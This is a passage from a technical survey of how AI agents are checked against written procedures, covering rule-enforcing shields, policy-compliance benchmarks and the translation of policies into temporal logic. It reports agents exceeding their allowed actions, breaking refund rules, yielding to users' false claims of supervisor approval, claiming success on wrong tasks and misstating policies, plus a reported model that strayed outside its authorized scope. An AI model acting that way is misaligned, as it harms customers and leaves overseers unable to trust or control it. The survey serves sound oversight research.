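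MENTOR is cheap to run. Anand and colleagues translated the manuals using a Claude subscription costing 100 dollars a month, and the most expensive labeller cost at most about one cent per task. They call the delay negligible, which is fair for the text version, but with token masking Qwen3 took roughly three times as long per retail task because it proposed about 12 calls instead of four.

### What happens after a shield blocks a step

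A shield's designer also has to decide what happens when an agent keeps trying to break a rule. Elkoussy and Perez compared two policies. Under "block-and-warn", the software blocks the call and explains why, but if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the software treats the repeat as a deliberate override and allows it. Under "soft-block", the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

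They measured compliance with a weighted score. If rule $i$ has weight $w_i$ and $V$ is the set of rules that the trace breaks, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the shop gives R1, R2 and R3 a weight of 3 each and R4 a weight of 1. An agent that breaks only R4 scores 0.9. It would score 0 under the all-or-nothing measure of Cao and colleagues. A partial score makes improvement easier to see, but a high average can hide a serious breach.

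The tests used 12 kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists, and the longest required 50 tool calls. The tools had meaningless names and did simple arithmetic, so a model could not guess the procedure from general knowledge. The software ran each procedure correctly once and derived the rules from the resulting trace. The table shows the average score of seven models.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
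|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved the scores of five of the seven models. The two that got slightly worse had the highest scores without enforcement, so interruptions may do more harm than good when an agent is already following the procedure fairly well. Ending the run gave three models lower scores than no enforcement did. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their reported scores it was the worst for only three.

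Part of the harm from ending a run comes from the scoring, which counts each step the agent had left as a violation. But a half-finished procedure can be harmful in practice too. If the software stops the refund agent after it has paid the customer but before it has recorded the payment, the next agent may pay again. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response might instead be to undo the earlier steps or call a person.

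AgentLTL can also check an agent's answer against its trace. One rule requires every file name, number and other identifier in the answer to appear in some tool result. In a test with questions about Python code, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of them correctly with its default prompt, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez think the models were recalling well-known code from training. A refund agent that recited a plausible policy from memory would be a problem even if the policy happened to be right. The rule has the same loophole as R1, though, because an agent that refuses to answer mentions no identifiers and therefore complies.

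### Training a model on the same rules

Since the compliance score can be calculated automatically, Elkoussy and Perez also used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The model attempted each of 300 simplified tasks 16 times, and reinforcement learning made the better attempts more likely. Compliance made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and similarity to the reference trace each made up a quarter.

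On 39 tasks that followed two patterns absent from training, the number of correct answers rose from three (7.7 per cent) to 18 (46.2 per cent), and the compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803. When the tasks followed familiar patterns but the tools had new names, accuracy rose by about the same amount and compliance by 0.125, so the model had evidently learned more than a list of tool names. On the full benchmark it also needed about nine calls per task instead of 50, because the original model had often got stuck in loops.

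The reward combined three components, so the result does not show how much the formal rules contributed. Training also did not help with branches inside nested loops, where the model still got every answer wrong. An average compliance score of 0.8 is a big improvement for a small model but far too low for handling payments. The obvious design would use the rules to train the network and then to check it.

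### A neural network as the checker

A shield built from formulas has trouble with rules about conversation. Suppose the shop requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a refund. The refund call looks exactly the same whether or not the customer said yes. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, prove that no amount of cleverness can compensate for the missing information. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ the history before it, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the call complies given both. A checker that uses only the call has an unavoidable extra error, measured as squared error, of

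$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\big].$$

If half of identical refund calls follow a confirmation and half do not, $p$ is either 1 or 0, and the extra error is 1/4. Such a checker can do no better than score every refund 0.5, which is useless for telling confirmed refunds from unconfirmed ones.

A state machine remembers earlier calls, so this result does not rule one out, but a state machine cannot use the customer's messages unless something turns them into propositions. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. They therefore use a second language model as the checker. Before each call that would change the database, the checker reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call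 or blocks it with advice on what to do next.

The table shows the percentage of the 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts. ToolGuard is a set of fixed Python checks without access to the conversation.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard lowered the scores of two agents because it blocked too many legitimate changes. With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused correctly in every attempt on the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. But GPT 5.4 and Gemini became no more reliable at carrying out permitted requests, so their whole gain came from refusals. Having GPT 5.4 review its own calls with the same policy and checklist helped less, raising its score by four points.

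Kang and colleagues report a gain of one task out of 114 in each of the other two domains, from 59.6 to 60.5 per cent in retail and from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent in telecom. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later system from the same team, raised GPT 5.4's score in telecom from 19 to 61 per cent. It turned each policy into a workflow graph, recorded the current position in it, and had a neural checker guide the agent to the next step. This result supports MENTOR's main lesson, that agents need guidance as well as prohibitions, and suggests that a neural checker can benefit from an explicit record of the procedure.

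False claims from users can still cause a neural checker to make mistakes, though. When users falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent, even with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard also does not check read-only calls, so it would not enforce R1, because opening an order only reads data. Kang and colleagues write that their system "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence".

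It is fairly clear that the refund agent should use code to check identity, dates and amounts, and a neural checker to judge whether the customer really confirmed. MENTOR cannot yet make that judgment because it checks only tool calls and, according to Anand and colleagues, is unsuitable for tasks that require interaction with people.

### What a shield guarantees

A shield built from formulas can guarantee that an agent never executes a step that breaks a rule or makes a breach unavoidable. The proof is a simple induction. The run starts from a position where compliance is possible, and the shield allows only steps that preserve this, whatever result comes back. The network's weights do not appear anywhere in the argument, so the guarantee survives a new model, an unusual case or a very persuasive customer. It depends on these conditions instead:

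1. Every action that could break the rule goes through the shield, including anything the agent does from a command line.
2. The formula means what the shop meant by the rule.
3. The propositions and values are true. If the verification tool accepts a stolen password, the shield will open the order to a thief.
4. The model of the environment includes every result that could occur.
5. Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. Two agents might each check an 80-dollar order at the same moment and each pay 50 dollars, although either refund alone would be fine.
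6. A blocked call stays blocked, even if the agent insists or the shield crashes.

Real systems deliberately relax the last condition. Block-and-warn lets a repeated call through. MENTOR normally stops an agent from ending a task with open duties, but on MANTRA it lifted this restriction after 25 calls, because an agent that cannot finish would otherwise run until it hit the overall limit. Both choices are reasonable in an experiment, but a payment system should hand the case to a person instead.

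Even when all six conditions hold, the shield does not guarantee that the agent will finish. It also cannot judge hardship under R5, but it can control the exception. The shop could replace the flat ban on late refunds with

$$\neg\,\text{late\_refund}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\text{supervisor\_approved},$$

and let the network decide when to ask. The customer who was in hospital could then get a refund for the coat on day 34. The shield would guarantee that a supervisor had approved it, and the supervisor would have to decide whether the hospital stay was a good enough reason.

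## How closely neural agents keep to a procedure as tasks grow longer

A shield takes work to build, and its value depends on how often an agent would break the rules without one. Two benchmarks measure this: SOPBench, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and SOP-Bench, from Amazon. Both are named after the standard operating procedure (SOP), the document in which a company sets out the steps its staff must follow.

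### SOPBench: checking before acting

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow rules in seven customer-service domains, with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. The agent reads the rules in ordinary language. Its tools do not enforce them, so it can break them, and a program that holds the same rules as code records whether it does.

They published an earlier version with five domains and 663 tasks as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Each task there centres on one main action, such as scheduling a driving test, and the action has conditions. Sometimes all of them must hold (the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test). Sometimes one is enough (a password or a social security number), and sometimes the agent must check them in a fixed order. The test cases vary which conditions are true, so the right response is sometimes to act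 and sometimes to refuse. A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

1. The agent never took an action whose conditions were unmet.
2. The final database matches the one that the rule-enforcing program produces.
3. The agent made every required check before the main action.

The third requirement rules out lucky guesses. If the shop's agent pays a refund without looking up the order's date, and the order happens to be 12 days old, the agent can still meet the first two requirements.

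In the AgentOrca tests, GPT-4o passed 69 per cent of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 31 per cent. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 92 per cent in healthcare, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4o. Healthcare was the only domain in which Li and colleagues could afford to run o1. When users tried to talk the agent into ignoring a rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's healthcare score fell to 25 per cent. Results were similar on the larger SOPBench, which tested 18 models. The reasoning model o4-mini-high did well, while many other strong models passed between 30 and 50 per cent of cases.

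These models are old, and scores have risen a lot since. In 2026, Anand and colleagues tested agents with and without their MENTOR shield on parts of AgentOrca. Without it, Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed all five attempts on 82 per cent of banking tasks and 87 per cent of healthcare tasks. GPT-4o had managed 65 and 74 per cent on a single attempt. The samples of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fairly small open model now seems more dependable on these procedures than a leading model was in early 2025. The procedures are short, though, averaging fewer than three conditions per action.

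### SOP-Bench: what makes a procedure hard

Amazon's *SOP-Bench* uses longer documents. Industry experts wrote the procedures, which cover work such as registering patients, inspecting aircraft and checking that a business is genuine. A language model then refined the text and generated the tools and data, and people checked the results. The first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reported average success rates of 27 and 48 per cent for two designs of agent. The current version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks. Claude 4 Opus achieved the best average, 72.4 per cent, with a harness that makes the model write out its reasoning between tool calls. Both the tasks and the models changed between versions, so the rise does not measure progress alone.

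Results also vary widely around the average. The best combination of model and harness got every patient registration right, but the best combination for business checks got only 58 per cent right. The harness can matter as much as the procedure. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus succeeded 97 per cent of the time with written reasoning and 45 per cent with a simpler loop.

One might expect procedures with more steps to be harder, but two from the benchmark suggest otherwise.

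| | Detecting referral abuse (hard version) | Annotating video |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 28 | 8 |
| Decision points | 12 | 2 |
| Length of the document in tokens | 2,576 | 4,492 |
| Tools available | 6 | 26 |
| Average success (per cent) | 84 | 28 |

Success was three times as likely on the procedure with more than three times as many steps. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most, but they tested the effect of unneeded tools separately. Only six of the 26 video tools are needed. When the researchers removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8 to 37 per cent. So similar-looking tools explain part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed most of the time without them.

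Nandi and colleagues also recorded how often the agent declared a task complete. Claude 4 Opus did so almost every time, even though it got at least a quarter of the tasks wrong, so a manager who tracked only completions would have missed these errors.

The paper stresses that newer models can do worse. Between Claude 4 and Claude 4.5, Opus fell from 72.4 to 68.3 per cent and Sonnet from 68.7 to 63.3, but with the plainer loop both hardly changed. This is weak evidence of a real decline. The paper's own comparison is between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are different sizes of model. Its advice to test a new model before switching to it is still sensible.

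All these scores may be too high, because SOP-Bench's evaluator accepts some incorrect traces. Anand and colleagues found that it doesn't check what the agent enters in its tool calls. The simulated tool for registering patients doesn't check this either, and returns the correct stored result regardless. Qwen3 benefited from this, and so did an unshielded Llama 3.1, which had entered something that contradicted its own lookups in 48 per cent of its successful registrations. Nobody has repeated this check on the Claude runs, but the best systems scored 100 per cent on patient registration, and that score is weaker evidence of procedure-following than it seems.

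### Counting only the successes that follow the rules

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues tried to remove such false successes from τ-bench. Their procedure-aware evaluation counts a success only if none of six grounds for disqualification applies. The table shows how much this lowers each model's scores, in per cent.

| Model and domain | Success, one attempt | Without violations | Success, all four attempts | Without violations |
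|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

The stricter count reverses the order of two models in retail. Mistral completed more tasks than Kimi, but Kimi completed more of them properly.

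Some of the six grounds concern poor service rather than broken rules, so the table overstates how often agents broke the rules. Cao and colleagues also report the share of runs in which every action complied with the policy, whether or not the run succeeded. GPT-5 did best, with 91 per cent of retail runs and 84 per cent of airline runs, followed by Kimi with 73 and 77 per cent and Mistral with 50 and 36 per cent.

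Cao and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements by reading all 131 successful airline runs it had flagged for violations, and agreed with about 94 per cent of its verdicts. GPT-5 therefore raised few false alarms, but the check did not measure how many violations it missed.

The models broke the rules in different ways. Forbidden actions were GPT-5's most common violation (35 per cent of its total). It also often promised to do something once the customer agreed, then never made the tool call. Nearly half of Kimi's violations were false statements about the policy. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. A shield on tool calls would stop GPT-5's forbidden actions, but it would not stop an agent from telling customers about rules that don't exist.

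None of these studies tested a flagship model from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The most recent large proprietary model they tested is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anand and colleagues also ran two small proprietary models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on their own benchmark. Without a shield, Haiku succeeded in all five attempts on 23 to 64 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. The late-2026 flagships may well do much better, but these studies do not show by how much.

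### The arithmetic of length

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability

$$p^n.$$

At 99 per cent reliability per step, 100 steps succeed 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, they succeed 90 per cent of the time. The formula also gives the number of steps an agent can complete half the time:

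$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9 per cent, the task can be 693 steps long. This tenfold increase in length corresponds to a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which may partly explain why METR's time horizons keep growing quickly after shorter benchmarks level off.

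Real steps are not independent, and this can make the estimate too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when agents correct their own errors. A programming agent that writes a faulty line often finds the fault when it runs the tests. If an agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, the chance of finishing with none left is

$$\big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n.$$

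With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.9$, the agent succeeds on a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time, as it would if it made a tenth as many errors.

However, repairing errors improves an agent's results more than its adherence to a procedure. An agent that refunds 50 dollars too little can pay the difference later, but if it opens an order before verifying the customer, it has broken R1 and no later step can change that. For rules like this, $c$ is zero, so an agent can become very good at finishing long tasks while still breaking rules along the way.

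The estimate is too optimistic when one error leads to others. If the agent misreads an order's date and writes "purchased last week" in its notes, every later decision that relies on the notes will also be wrong. This doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, which depends only on what happens before the first error, but it can increase the number of wrong refunds in a bad run from one to ten.

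### Succeeding every time

The shop's agent handles the same kind of request again and again, so its work also grows longer across cases. The measure pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, is meant to capture this. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $m$ tasks, the score is

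$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{\,k},$$

which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power $k$. If every task has a 90 per cent chance, the score for eight attempts is 43 per cent. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the average is still 90 per cent, but so is the score for eight attempts.

GPT-5's retail results lie between these extremes. It succeeded without violations on 58 per cent of single attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, it should have done so four times in a row on 11 per cent of them ($0.58^4$), but it managed 24 per cent, so some kinds of request were much riskier than others. Even so, it succeeded without violations at least once in four attempts on 87 per cent of the tasks. The shop could send the riskiest kinds of request to a person, but it can't tell in advance which of the remaining cases will go wrong by chance.

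### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long tasks comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually, and checked every move with a simulator. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which a small boat has to carry pairs of people across a river without breaking rules about who may be left together.

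The models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their token limit. The most important result for procedure-following came from a variation on the Tower of Hanoi test, in which Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt. The model only had to carry out the algorithm, but it still failed at about the same size as before.

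Critics replied within days. The most widely shared response was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of a Claude model and partly as a joke. It makes three objections. First, the largest Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can write within its output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so models lost marks on puzzles that cannot be solved. Third, the models did well when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves.

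The first objection is right about the largest towers, but a tower of eight discs takes only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit. The second objection is correct, but it affects only the larger River Crossing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Compounding errors better explain the sudden collapse in the Hanoi results. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with 99 per cent accuracy per move would solve five discs 73 per cent of the time, seven discs 28 per cent, eight discs 8 per cent and ten discs almost never. Its success rate would fall sharply even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Compounding cannot explain the results on River Crossing, where a model that nearly always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, went wrong after about four. Familiarity may be the reason, since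 the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and River Crossing with three pairs is less common.

The third objection helps the symbolic side. A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi can state the procedure, but ordinary software executes it. The result supports Leung, Shen and Ye's argument that models can often state a procedure they cannot carry out reliably. This evidence comes from older models, though, and later ones have written out valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools.

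### When a model reads its own mistakes

The Apple puzzles test both working out what to do and doing it many times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second ability in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and later turns require the same skills as the first.

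Even so, accuracy fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, including small ones that were almost perfect on the first turn. A test of single steps would have rated those small models about equal to the larger ones.

The decline might have happened because the growing conversation made the dictionary harder to use, or because the models were influenced by their earlier mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories, some with only correct answers and others with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at the same late turn. Accuracy dropped somewhat even after a perfect history, so length alone had some effect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on the next step. They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before,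 so a transcript full of wrong sums makes it more likely to produce another.

Larger models handled longer tasks better, but they were no better at coping with their own errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, plausibly because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. They could also carry out far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

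So neural agents have a good way to address at least one cause of accumulating errors. But a running total is easier than a refund, because the model can recalculate each sum from information still in its context. If the refund agent wrongly recorded that a customer had passed verification, better arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The agent would have to check the original tool result again instead of relying on its own record.

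### A million steps without an error

At the end of 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported a much longer run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh call of the model. The call receives the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and returns a move and the resulting position. Software discards any answer that is badly formatted or unusually long, since such answers are more likely to be wrong. It keeps requesting answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case),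 the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 99.8 per cent. A run of a million steps would have essentially no chance of success without voting, but about a 99 per cent chance with $k = 3$. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

This is an impressive demonstration that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, but programmers supplied most of the structure. They divided the task into single moves and wrote the rule for choosing each one into the prompt. Their software carried the position from one call to the next, decided which answers to reject and counted the votes. The model only had to apply a two-sentence rule to the position it was given. Each call started afresh, so its context never included a long conversation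 or the model's earlier mistakes. Such a system is hard to call purely neural, and a dozen lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle in seconds.

The method would be more useful for steps that code cannot perform, such as deciding whether a customer has confirmed a refund. The shop could ask the model several times and act only on a clear majority. This works if the errors are random. But if the policy says "30 days", meaning from purchase, and the model counts from delivery every time, the majority answer will be wrong. GPT-5's uneven retail results suggest that a fair share of real errors repeat in this way. The shop would also have to know how to divide a refund conversation into steps, which is harder because customers' behavior does not follow a rule that fits in two sentences.

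### Prohibitions fade faster than instructions to act

Length may also affect some kinds of rule more than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to compare rules that require something with rules that forbid something. Each trial was a simulated session in which the agent investigated a fault in a web application. Early on, it read a file with eight rules. Three required it to include something in every response, such as a particular incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

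Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Gamage reports results for individual rules over time for four models, and three showed this pattern. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, rarely broke any rule at any length, so the decline in compliance is not inevitable.

Gamage also varied what filled the context. In some trials the agent had 20 extra cloud-computing tools, whose descriptions added about 10,000 tokens. In others it had 20 monitoring tools with descriptions of similar length but no connection to cloud operations. In the two models tested with both sets, the content of the tool descriptions accounted for at least 62 per cent of the harm. Across the whole study, failures rose with the amount of text in the context, not the number of turns. This fits the SOP-Bench result, where removing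 unneeded tools almost doubled the success rate. Long tasks seem to harm language models' performance more through distracting text than through the number of steps. The two models with this comparison are not among the four with results for individual rules, so it is unknown whether the extra tools weaken prohibitions in particular.

Gamage attributes the fading to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a network's input affects the next token. On this account, the rules carry less weight as other text accumulates. But Gamage accessed the models through interfaces that do not reveal attention, and the fading may have a simpler cause. A response that begins with a required label gives the next response an example to copy, while one that obeys a ban on bullet points does not. Breaking the ban even once leaves a bad example in the conversation, like the wrong sums in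 Sinha and colleagues' histories.

The study has weaknesses that matter for the refund agent. All eight rules concern formatting, and headings and bullet points are a natural way to format a detailed incident report. Gamage chose such rules because a program can check them exactly, and argues that "never use bullet points" is structured like "never disclose internal service hostnames". But developers train models to protect secrets, not to avoid bullet points, so models may follow important prohibitions for longer. Gamage agrees that this is untested. The abstract also describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model, but in the experiment the agent read them in a file during the conversation. Models may give standing instructions more weight.

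If the pattern does hold for real rules, it affects most of the shop's procedure. R2 and R3 are prohibitions, and so, in effect, is R1, since it forbids opening the order before verification. R1 is also an ordering rule, the kind that agents broke most often in Elkoussy and Perez's tests. Only R4 requires the agent to do something. A supervisor who checked only that every conversation ended with a message about the outcome could see perfect compliance even if the agent was paying refunds on old orders.

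Gamage found that repeating the rules before compliance breaks down restores it, but it is hard to know when to repeat them. Mistral's compliance fell below half at an estimated 10.6 turns, with a confidence interval of 5 to 16.7. A shield would avoid this problem for R1 to R3, because they prohibit tool calls, which is the kind of rule a shield enforces most easily, and its stored rules do not degrade as the task grows longer.

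### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The most serious recent report of an agent exceeding its limits concerns GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, which is the set of systems and actions that its task permits. The prohibition on acting outside that scope is especially important for an agent with access to a company's network.

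The report is second-hand, relayed by Reuters from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), and can't be compared with the benchmark scores above. It is still evidence against the idea that such failures will simply disappear in newer models, because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect record in OpenAI's earlier test of the same thing. Either the next version behaved worse, or the new tests exposed something the old test had missed.

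## How written rules become formal ones

A shield's stored rules remain intact over long tasks, but they can be wrong from the start. Someone has to translate a policy document written for people into formulas, and the shield enforces those formulas even if they differ from what the shop intended. The agent can then break the intended rule repeatedly while its log records no violations.

### Two readings of 30 days

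R2 limits refunds to orders under 30 days old, which leaves open when the count begins. Suppose a customer buys a coat on 1 March, receives it on 8 March and asks for a refund on 3 April. The programmer could write either of these conditions:

$$\text{today} - \text{purchase\_date} < 30 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{today} - \text{delivery\_date} < 30.$$

The first gives 33 days and blocks the refund, while the second gives 26 days and allows it. Both are precise, but a solver cannot determine which one the shop meant. An unsure employee would ask a manager. A programmer may not notice the choice, and the formula then applies the same reading to every customer.

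Mistakes that make the formula too strict are easier to find, because customers complain. When the formula is too loose, the customers who benefit have no reason to mention it, and the shop may pay improper refunds for months.

R5, the rule about reasonable exceptions for hardship, has no agreed formal content. The shop could replace it with "a hospital stay of at least seven days, with a doctor's letter", which a program can check. But that is a different rule, and it would not cover a customer whose house burned down.

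### How MENTOR translates a manual

In autoformalization, a language model translates natural-language rules into a formal language. This could ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that held back expert systems, at least where a manual already contains the knowledge. Anand and colleagues use autoformalization to build their shield, MENTOR, with three language-model agents and an ordinary program.

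1. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, and writes temporal formulas and constraints on values.
2. The evaluator invents test traces from the manual, each a series of tool calls with their results, and labels each one compliant or non-compliant.
3. The program applies the formulas to the traces and lists every case where the verdict differs from the label.
4. The translator either revises the formulas or contests the label with an argument from the manual, which the evaluator then reviews.
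5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disputes by consulting the manual. The loop ends when the formulas agree with all the traces or after a fixed number of rounds.

The coat example could serve as a test trace. If the translator counts from purchase and the evaluator counts from delivery, the program reports a conflict, which reveals the ambiguity before it affects a customer. The manual does not contain the answer, so the orchestrator can only pick a reading, whereas a person at the shop could decide what the rule means.

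If both agents count from purchase, no conflict appears. This could easily happen because Anand and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 5, for the loop, and agents that share a model tend to make the same misreadings. The traces may also not reveal a mistake that only one agent makes. A formula with "at most 30 days" in place of "under 30 days" gives a wrong verdict only on day 30, so tests on days 5, 12 and 40 would all pass. Anand and colleagues therefore describe agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. They add that human experts also find this kind of translation difficult.

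The choice of translating model made a large difference in one of the two domains tested. The small agent Qwen3 completed 64 per cent of the operations tasks in all three attempts with formulas by Claude Opus 5, but 34 per cent with formulas by a Claude Sonnet model. On the retail tasks, it completed 46 per cent with the Sonnet formulas and 39 per cent with the Opus formulas, a difference within the margin of error. A business with only one translation of its manual would not know whether a different model's translation would change its results much.

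### How often translations are wrong

A well-formed translation can still be wrong, so the usual test is semantic equivalence, which means that exactly the same traces satisfy the translation and the correct formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested for equivalence on 5,900 pairs of sentences and temporal formulas. Software generated random formulas and used fixed templates to turn them into stiff English, which three language models then paraphrased. The table shows the percentage of correct translations when the prompt included a few worked examples. The right-hand column uses 42 simpler formulas from an older benchmark.

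| Model | New benchmark | Older, simpler formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7 | 69.0 |

Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and their temporal operators more deeply nested. The hardest formulas have nine levels of nesting, which no reasonable policy would contain, while R1 has a single temporal operator. The propositions were also meaningless placeholders, so the models could not use common sense to guess the intended order. These figures therefore probably underestimate accuracy on a refund policy.

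Some of the measured errors came from faulty paraphrases rather than from the translators. Three capable models had been told to reword sentences without changing their meaning. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases on which every model tested had failed, and ended up rewriting 29 per cent of all the paraphrases. Average scores rose by about ten points. People who reword rules in company manuals for clarity presumably do no better than the paraphrasing models.

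The older benchmark comes from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). Bayat and colleagues cite accuracies of 95 to 100 per cent from it, far above what they measured on the same formulas, so the prompts and the scoring must matter a lot. The older study also found that accuracy dropped severely when a model had to connect the propositions to objects in a concrete world. The shop's agent must also make such connections, for example between "identity verified" and a successful check.

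Training can reduce the errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that is rewarded during training when a symbolic program accepts its output. This method improved semantic equivalence by more than 30 per cent, in relative terms, over training on example translations alone.

### Asking people to confirm the translation

Bayat and colleagues also require the user's approval before anything runs. A program uses fixed templates to turn the finished formula back into an English sentence for the user to check. This step doesn't use a language model, which could write a sentence that hides a mistake in the formula.

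The mistake can still be hard to see in English. One template reads "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds". Applied to R1, it gives something like "the order stays closed until the identity check succeeds", which a shop manager would approve. But the template is for the ordinary "until" operator, and R1 needs "weak until", which does not require the check ever to succeed.

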